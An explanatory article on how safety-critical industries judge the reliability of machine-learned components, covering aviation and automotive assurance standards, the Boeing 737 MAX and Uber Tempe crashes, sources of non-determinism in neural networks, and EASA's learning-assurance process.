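# Reliability standards for learned components in safety-critical software

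## What a learned component is, and the two ways of judging it

Safety-critical software, following the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), is software whose malfunction can harm people, the environment or property. It brakes cars, steers airliners and sets the dose in infusion pumps. Engineers rarely let software control dangerous machinery directly until about 1980, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recalls in a column for *Communications of the ACM*. Programmers wrote that software line by line. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The term here includes the data processing that a component needs to run. Engineers and regulators have to decide how reliable a learned component must be before lives depend on it, and what evidence would show that it is. Some compare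 it with people doing the same task, while others hold it to the assurance standards that industry wrote for conventional software.

### Failure, hazard, reliability and safety

A system is the whole that acts in the world, such as a car with its cameras, computers, brakes and perhaps a driver. A component is one part of a system. Software is always a component, because it outputs only bits, and physical harm usually takes physical energy. Leveson's example is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it caused an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

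In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, as set out in its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. Failures can cause hazards, but a hazard can also arise while every component works as specified.

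Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as a mean time between failures or as the inverse, a failure rate. For example, a mean time of 10,000 hours between failures is a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either one without the other.

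The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal for legs of that kind. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines when it received them, and the lander fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

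A similar logic contributed to two deaths in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed fast in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. The aircraft's systems allowed the thrust reversers to open only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The spoilers, panels on the wing that help to slow the aircraft, could deploy only if the shock absorbers were compressed in the same way or the wheel speed on both sides was above 72 knots. The right gear touched the runway 770 metres from its threshold, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only after that, and the pilots could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment, killing a pilot and a passenger. The main cause was the crew's decision to continue the landing, but a more reliable copy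 of the same braking logic would have caused the same nine-second delay.

Conversely, a system that shuts down into a harmless state at every fault may be unreliable but quite safe. Leveson goes further and wants engineers to stop basing their confidence on probability estimates at all. She writes that in virtually all of the hundreds of accident reports she has examined, the system's risk assessment had concluded that the accident could not or would not happen. But accident reports cover only systems that had accidents, so they don't show how often such estimates are right.

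### How developers train a component

Consider a detector that finds pedestrians in the images from a car's front camera. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so developers collect examples. A human annotator draws a box around each object in each image and gives the box a label: pedestrian, cyclist, car. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. The training program feeds in an image, compares the resulting boxes with the annotator's, computes a number for the size of the error (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Then it repeats this with further images, many times over. In symbols, the network is a function f_w(x) of an image x, with weights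 w, and training searches for weights that make the average loss over n labelled images small:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here y_i is the annotator's answer for image x_i, and ℓ measures the error. When the loss stops falling, the developers freeze the weights and measure the error on images they kept out of training.

The procedure produces no rule about pedestrians that an engineer could read and check. The data are in effect the specification, as the National Academies committee puts it. That specification is incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser-scanner reading. Developers therefore rely on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels, but sometimes it does not. The examples may have gaps, annotators sometimes put boxes in the wrong place, and training tends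 to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network may also rely on a clue that happens to work in the training images. One network built to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

The word "failure" is hard to apply to a learned component. If a failure is a departure from requirements, and the requirements are in effect a large set of labelled images, then no written requirement covers an image unlike any in the set. People still call a missed pedestrian in such an image a failure, because anyone looking at it can see the pedestrian, and the hazard is the same whatever the miss is called.

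Developers limit the problem by limiting the conditions in which the system may work. Its operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in standards) is the set of conditions it is designed and approved for, such as motorways by day in good weather. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the domain of the whole system from that of the learned component. If the system's domain includes light rain, for example, the component's domain has to cover the effects of light rain on camera images. The preprint *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes a method for defining both domains.

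Keeping a system inside its domain is harder than defining the domain. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital may later be used at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans, where cases that were rare in training are common, and its error rate rises. Engineers call this mismatch between training data and later data "distribution shift." A car can check whether it is still inside its domain by finding its position by satellite and looking for fog with its cameras, but a learned fog detector will sometimes be wrong too. New things also appear within the domain, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers gathered their images.

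### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

The word "deterministic" covers four separate properties, and a component may have some but not others. People often call conventional software deterministic and learned software non-deterministic.

*Run-to-run variation* means that the same input gives different outputs. In language models, much of it is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding program draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

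The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true sum of zero. He points out that a graphics processor can repeat the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and return identical bits each time, which counts against many engineers' explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The results vary because a server groups many users' requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. The rounding therefore changes with the load on the server. The server would return identical results if every user's requests recurred exactly, but a single user can't control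 the other users' requests.

To see how much this matters, He gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When he switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

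The repair made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the repaired software and 42 with an improved one. Testing one prompt on one model doesn't show how often answers diverge in general, but the lack of divergence after the repair is strong evidence for the diagnosis. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, achieved fully deterministic operation by building on the same routines. So engineers can largely remove run-to-run variation if they choose to. The repair doesn't correct errors, however, so a wrong answer would appear all 1,000 times.

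*Input sensitivity* means that a tiny change in the input can flip the output, even though the function is fixed. EASA and the company Daedalean have studied a neural network for aircraft that detects other air traffic visually. Suppose engineers freeze the weights of such a network and run it on a dedicated computer that always adds in the same order. The same image will then always produce the same output, so the network is deterministic in the run-to-run sense. But the same image practically never comes back. A greyscale image of one million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^1,000,000 possible values, and testers can try only a vanishing share of them. If the network reports traffic at a score of 0.5 or more, a distant aircraft might score 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next, after a little haze has altered a few pixels. The network would then stop reporting the aircraft,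 and nobody could have predicted at which frame.

Conventional software also has thresholds. The A320's spoilers had a threshold of 72 knots, and an engineer could look up that number and examine what happens on either side of it. A network's threshold is a surface in a space of a million dimensions, and no document records where it lies. A 2021 NASA presentation lists the challenges that EASA set out to address in its first guidelines, including a lack of predictability attributed to the statistical nature of learned components and the complexity of the models. These networks learn before installation, so their unpredictability does not come from learning in flight. Attackers can also search for inputs that flip the output. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects, and the National Academies committee found that accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard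 test of resistance to such attacks, had not risen much above 70 per cent.

*Retraining variation* means that a second training run produces a different model. The initial weights are random, and usually the order of the images is too, so two runs on the same data generally end with different weights. The two models may have nearly the same error rate but miss different pedestrians. Test results therefore apply only to the weights that were tested, and a developer who retrains has to ask how much of the old evidence still counts. Reusing the same random numbers helps, provided that the rounding also repeats, but exact repetition is not yet routine everywhere. In 2025, LMSYS still described reproducible reinforcement learning (training by reward) as something its developers were working towards. Even when a run can be repeated exactly, adding an image to the data will generally change the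 weights.

*Change after release* means that the component in service may differ from the one that was tested. A few systems keep learning in operation, but far more often the manufacturer sends out an update. The National Academies committee says that most industry-specific safety standards and regulations already require manufacturers or operators to control versions, and to test and recertify a system when they change it. It expects these duties to grow for learned components. It also says that a system in an open environment has to keep adapting, with new data, new training and adjusted controls whenever an unfamiliar kind of vehicle appears. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to update, but must show again that the system is safe each time they do.

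### The two approaches

The human-benchmark approach judges a learned component against people who do the same task. The pedestrian detector meets this standard if pedestrians are at least as safe in front of a car that relies on it as in front of a car with a human driver on the same roads. Human drivers also overlook pedestrians, and Leveson's column describes the human and the computer error in the same terms, as a controller with a wrong picture of the situation that does not brake in time. Analysts compare counted outcomes for the machine and for people, such as collisions per million miles. Since no finite count can prove two rates equal, they may set a margin beforehand and test whether the machine is worse by more than that margin. A finding that it is not is called non-inferiority. The comparison usually covers the whole car, because accident records do not isolate the effect of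 a driver's eyesight. The result does not depend on how the developers built the detector or what kind of mistakes it makes, as long as the total harm is no greater. The choice of human comparator affects the standard, since an average driver and a sober, attentive one perform differently.

The assurance approach starts from the harm that a fault could do. It judges the same detector by whether the developer has carried out and documented the checks that a software assurance standard requires of a part whose error can kill a pedestrian, and whether the results show an acceptable risk before the car goes into general use. The standard sets grades of rigour, called assurance levels, which rise with the severity of the possible harm. The work follows an order that the National Academies committee lays out for safety-critical systems generally. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely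 and how severe they are, and devise safeguards. They write safety requirements, design to meet them, and then verify that the system meets the requirements and validate that it is fit for its purpose. They continue to monitor and document the system throughout its life. For a learned component, learning assurance replaces the checks on hand-written code with planned checks on the data, the training and the resulting model. The documentation need not mention human performance. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. In aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Under this approach, a detector with a good record on the road can fall short if its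 developer cannot say what data went into it. Complete documentation also does not guarantee that a detector will perform as well as a careful driver.

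## How conventional safety standards set and check reliability

Civil aviation has the most developed form of the assurance approach. Its rules identify the harm an aircraft's equipment could cause, set a tolerable rate for that harm, and then specify the checks programmers must make on the code. For large airliners, the starting point is US regulation 25.1309, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply, though manufacturers may propose others.

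### One function, from hazard to assurance level

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) works through a small example, an aircraft lighting controller. The controller measures how the voltage across each attached device changes with the current, identifies the device from that curve, and then drives it. It can run the ordinary cabin lights or the emergency lights.

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider how the loss or malfunction of each function would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. This controller uses a neural network, but that makes no difference at this stage because the assessment covers what the function does, not how it was built.

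The lighting controller's possible failures range from having no safety effect to being catastrophic. If it detects no cabin lamps, the cabin lights stay dark, which has no safety effect because the emergency lights still work. Failing to detect any emergency lamps is hazardous. If the controller mistakes a working lamp for a broken one, mechanics replace it early, which is minor. If it mistakes a broken lamp for a working one, an emergency light stays dark while the system treats it as lit, which is major. If it mistakes some other device for a lamp and drives current through it, it could start a fire, which is catastrophic.

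Each severity class has a tolerable rate and, for software, an assurance level:

| Severity class | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or an overwhelmed crew | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
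| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The rates come from the FAA, and the counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for airborne software. "With independence" means that someone other than the author must check the work. Luettig and colleagues put the emergency lighting at level A and the cabin lighting at level D, although both could use the same controller.

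The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is a round number, not a count from any particular aircraft.

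Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average in the life of the fleet. That fits the FAA's verbal description of a condition that nobody expects to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type. But if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have nine accidents on average.

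Even when the calculated rate is low enough, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, so Luettig and colleagues' emergency lighting needs redundant parts of dissimilar design. Engineers therefore reach 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by designing systems in which a catastrophe requires more than one failure. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a second part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Both must occur to cause a catastrophe, so its rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

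### Why software gets a level and not a rate

This calculation works for parts that wear out or break at rates engineers can measure. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* contrasts these random hardware failures with systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing or the procedures. Software has only systematic failures. An error in the code is present in every copy, so two computers running the same program will fail on the same input, and multiplying their failure rates would be meaningless. No one can run a test long enough to observe a rate of one failure per billion hours, either.

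Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. The FAA still accepts this for simple systems. For complex systems, it acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the possible states, or impractical because there would be too many tests. Manufacturers may then use "development assurance", meaning planned checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them.

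Development assurance for airborne software usually follows DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and which is still the current edition. Developing software to a DO-178C level does not assign it a failure rate. Tables that print a rate beside each level, like the one above, can mislead on this point, because the rate applies to the aircraft's failure condition. Engineers use numbers for the hardware when they calculate that rate, but they account for the software with records of the work people did on it.

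### What the developer has to do

Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* distinguishes objectives, which the developer must meet, from activities, which are ways to meet them. Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification. In outline, the developer of the level A lighting software agrees a plan with the authority, writes requirements, and refines them until a programmer can code from them. The developer also records which code and tests correspond to each requirement, and reviewers check every stage. Finally, the developer submits a summary of the work and any deviations from the plan, and the authority approves the software as part of the aircraft or the equipment that contains it.

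Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

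A simplified version of the spoiler logic on the A320 that crashed in Warsaw makes a convenient example. It has three conditions: the left shock absorber is compressed (L), the right one is compressed (R), and the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots (W). The spoilers may deploy if (L and R) or W. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | L | R | W | Spoilers may deploy |
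|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in L and give different results, so L affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for R, and tests 3 and 4 show it for W. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

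Suppose the programmer had typed "L or R" where the requirement has "L and R". A tester at level B could run test 1 and a case in which all three conditions are false. The decision would be true once and false once, and the faulty code would give the right answer both times. Test 2 would expose the mistake, because the faulty code would deploy the spoilers with only one wheel strut compressed.

Coverage compares the tests with the code, however, so it cannot reveal a condition that is missing from both the code and the requirements. Test 2 also describes the aircraft in Warsaw during its nine seconds on the right gear alone. The requirements say the spoilers should stay in, and the code keeps them in, so it passes the test.

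*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that the procedure assumes engineers can specify the behaviour, trace it into the code and verify it with repeatable tests, but learned components undermine that assumption.

### Factories and cars

Outside aviation, the general standard for electronic safety equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Industries without their own standard use it directly, and others use it as a basis for writing one. Its grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs). Carmakers use ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, whose grades are called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs).

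| Standard | Current edition | Grades, mildest first | What sets the grade | Dangerous failures allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | 2011 | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure condition | No figure for the software |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far the safety function must reduce the risk | SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵; SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶; SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷; SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
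| ISO 26262 | 2018 | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability | No figure for the software |

The hourly bands in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* apply to functions that work continuously or often. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per demand rather than per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the limits as one dangerous failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

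Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* says software certified to SIL 3 for continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. Under IEC 61508, however, developers show what the standard calls systematic capability, chiefly through the methods they used to specify, write and test the program, rather than measuring the software's failure rate.

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a malfunction by imagining it in a particular driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a dark, winding country road. Engineers judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and whether someone could still avert the injury. A malfunction that most drivers could handle therefore gets a lower grade than one that few could. Only a malfunction in the top class on all three scales gets ASIL D, the highest grade. The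 standard has target values for hardware but sets no failure probability for software.

Both standards are under revision. IEC 61508 is in its second edition (IEC, 2010), which replaced the first edition of 1998. The IEC has put the third edition of the software part, which has new requirements for retesting software after a change, to a vote that closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). ISO has scheduled a twelve-week ballot, starting on 14 October 2026, on a draft of the new Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers supporting processes.

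### How well the process evidence supports the rate

Records of work can stand in for a failure rate only if more work reduces failures by about the right amount. The aviation figures make this look doubtful. Between levels B and A, the tolerable rate of the aircraft's failure condition drops by a factor of 100. The software developer has to meet two more objectives, one of them MC/DC, and twelve more objectives need an independent check. It would be surprising if that extra work made the code even roughly a hundred times less likely to fail, and no one has shown that it does.

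Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle*, makes a related complaint that the car standard substitutes good software engineering practice for software safety. A project can follow good practice and still build the wrong thing. Van Eikema Hommes sees the same problem in other industries' standards and says the assurance of software safety needs more research.

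Defenders of the standards can answer that DO-178C contains no promise of a factor of 100. Its levels require the most effort for the software that could do the most harm, and the tolerable rate for the aircraft also depends on redundancy and on the crew. The engineers who revised the previous edition, DO-178B, judged from experience rather than measurement that it demanded about the right effort for the confidence it gave. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), they therefore set out to write its successor "without raising the bar".

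The service record is the better reply. No fatal airliner crash is known to have resulted from certified code that departed from its requirements. Software has contributed to injuries, though. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 abruptly pitched nose-down twice off Western Australia, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew. A faulty unit sent spikes of false data, and the flight control computers failed to filter them out. Australian investigators traced this failure to a limitation in the filtering algorithm's design. They knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

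One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. A single event is weak evidence for any rate, and 28 million hours are far too few to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Still, a process that regularly let dangerous errors through would have produced a much worse safety record.

Aviation's safety record can't show how much of the credit belongs to the software process. Luettig and colleagues attribute aviation's decades of safety to rigorous certification, but certification covers far more than code. Airliners also have redundant computers, trained pilots who can take over, and manufacturers with long experience of similar designs. Modern airliner software has generally gone through some version of DO-178, so there is no comparable fleet without it. This may not matter much to an aviation regulator as long as all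 these safeguards stay in place, but it matters a good deal to anyone who expects the software process alone to give a car or a drone a similar record.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The requirements are often the weakest part of the process, and weak requirements can lead to accidents such as the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle. During development, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

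MCAS acted on the reading of one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots raised it again, more than 20 times, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. A false reading set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died. In both cases the code met its requirements by moving the tail when it received a high angle reading, and more thorough coverage testing would have confirmed this behaviour.

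The mistake came earlier, when Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would promptly recognise and correct it. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour is tolerable for that class, and the ban on single failures does not apply because it covers only catastrophic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced a false sensor reading and the burst of other cockpit warnings it sets off. A US House committee later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had found the outcome catastrophic.

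The standards arguably already contained the check that would have caught this. Development assurance includes validating the requirements, and an assessment that classed the hazard as catastrophic would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. But that assessment depends on predicting what pilots will do, and such a prediction is much harder to verify than code. In its 2024 circular, the FAA still does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew errors. Analysts may assume that the crew will carry out a remedy if they can recognise the failure and the remedy doesn't overload them, although complex cases may need confirmation in a simulator or in flight. The circular also implements Congress's 2020 instruction, given after the crashes, that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times.

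ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes the nominal performance of a system. Another standard therefore has to address a braking function that works exactly as specified but has an unsafe specification.

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors, limited it to one activation each time the angle rose too high, and restricted its force so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the control column. All three fixes changed the software's requirements, and programmers then wrote code to meet them.

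## What breaks when the component is learned, and the standards written to repair it

The conventional process depends on written rules at every stage. Boeing could repair MCAS by changing such rules, but a learned pedestrian detector has none.

### Where the conventional chain breaks

A requirement to brake when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away translates easily into code. The program divides the distance to the obstacle by the closing speed and signals the brakes if the result is below 1.5. A tester can check each of those steps.

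The requirement "detect pedestrians" does not break down into more detailed requirements in this way. An engineer might begin with "detect upright shapes between 0.5 and 2.2 metres tall that have two legs". That leaves out a person in a wheelchair, someone in a long coat and a child half hidden by a parked car, but it includes a shop-window mannequin. Adding clauses brings more exceptions. The National Academies committee finds it unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise accepts that it may be difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by deriving its requirements from those of the system.

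Machine learning also breaks the link between requirements and code. The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing an aviation standard for learned components. A slide presentation on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists the traceability of source code to functional requirements among the premises that machine learning undermines. Reviewers use such traces to find code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended. But a weight of 0.0173 in the twelfth layer of a detector can't be traced to any particular requirement, since it and millions of other weights each contribute a little to the answer for many different images. Reviewers would have to reject all these weights if they strictly required traceability, and would need another way to find unintended behaviour if they waived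 it.

Developers can still measure code coverage, but it provides very little information. The program that runs a typical network consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and set negative results to zero. Processing a single photograph usually executes nearly every statement. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless but leave the coverage just as high.

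Researchers have instead proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests that raised this share. They found that as coverage rose, the tests detected fewer defects and their inputs became less natural.

### Harm without a fault

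The industry wrote ISO 21448 (2022), *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for the cases that ISO 26262 excludes, in which a car does harm although every part works as designed. Its central term is functional insufficiency, which covers gaps in a specification and limits on performance. A camera that cannot see into low sun has a performance limit even when new. The limit becomes dangerous only under a triggering condition, such as a pedestrian crossing with the sun behind her.

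The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows both kinds of insufficiency. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The board named as the main cause the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Inspecting the automation for broken parts would not have revealed its faults.

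ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers deal with known hazards by redesigning the function or narrowing the operating domain. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both car standards to learned components. It covers the data sets, the training and the argument that the trained component is safe enough, but leaves developers to derive the acceptable error rate for each component from their own safety analysis. ISO can issue a "publicly available specification" (PAS) like this one faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

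In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report for industry in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, no such methods are known. A technical report contains only guidance, so the two bodies have been working on a successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

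### EASA's W-shaped process

A concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024 gives the most detailed public account of how to replace the broken checks. It defines learning assurance as planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. The component must also be robust and must generalise, which means working on data that was not used in training.

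Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests at each stage. EASA's process for learned components is a W, made of two Vs. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests on the developer's computers. In the second, engineers build that model into the aircraft's equipment and test it again. Conventional methods still apply to the requirements for the component as a whole, at the top of the W, and to all the ordinary software around it.

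To build a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot on approach (similar to one of EASA's examples), a developer starts with the operating domain and lists the range of each parameter that could matter, such as distance, altitude, time of day and weather. The component also needs parameters that the aircraft as a whole does not, such as image contrast and blur from vibration. The developer also records how some ranges depend on others, and specialists then review the list for errors and gaps. Outsiders can criticise the resulting document, which makes it better than an unstated assumption. But if nobody thinks of fresh snow at the runway's edge, it will be missing from the list and from any later checks based on that list.

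The developer next writes data requirements that specify how accurate the images and labels must be, where each image came from, how to protect the files from corruption and how independent the data sets must be of each other. The amount of data is the hardest requirement to justify. The National Academies committee suggests training on growing samples, plotting accuracy against the number of examples, and extrapolating to the target. Such curves often follow a power law. If the error falls with the square root of the number of examples, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data, and if it falls with the fourth root, 10,000 times as much. The developer may therefore choose a target it can afford and rely on the rest of the system to handle the remaining errors.

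To test whether a data set is complete, the developer can divide every parameter into ranges, which cuts the domain into cells, and count the images in each cell. With ten ranges each, five parameters give 100,000 cells and ten parameters give 10 billion. No data set fills the larger grid, so someone has to decide which cells matter. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis. EASA concluded from the results that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

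The data must also be representative, meaning that conditions appear in them about as often as they will in service. Standard statistical tests can compare the spread of altitudes or times of day with the expected spread. These tests are less useful for the content of images, because nobody can list every possible background. Completeness and representativeness conflict. If one approach in 10,000 has low sun on a wet runway, a representative set of 100,000 approaches contains about ten. A developer who adds a thousand more makes the set more complete but less representative. When calculating an overall error rate, the developer can largely solve this by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, provided the developer knows those frequencies.

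Finally, the developer divides the data into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions, but uses the test set for neither. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the others. Taken literally, this rule would allow one frame from a video of a landing approach into the training set and the next, almost identical frame into the test set. The model could then score well by memorizing that approach. Keeping all the data from each flight, or better, each airport, in a single set makes the test much more demanding.

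Before training, the developer documents the network's structure, the loss function, how the initial weights are set, and the acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness. The developer must also confirm that the system can't learn in operation. Complete records would let another engineer repeat the training, but they don't show what any of the weights does.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in service. The classical version uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. With n training examples, and a probability δ that the bound fails, it is:

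gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a vision network, and the developer has one million images. With δ at 1 per cent, the bound is 0.83. Under this bound, a detector that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on up to 83 per cent of images in service. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. For now it points to bounds that are calculated from test results and do not depend on the model's complexity.

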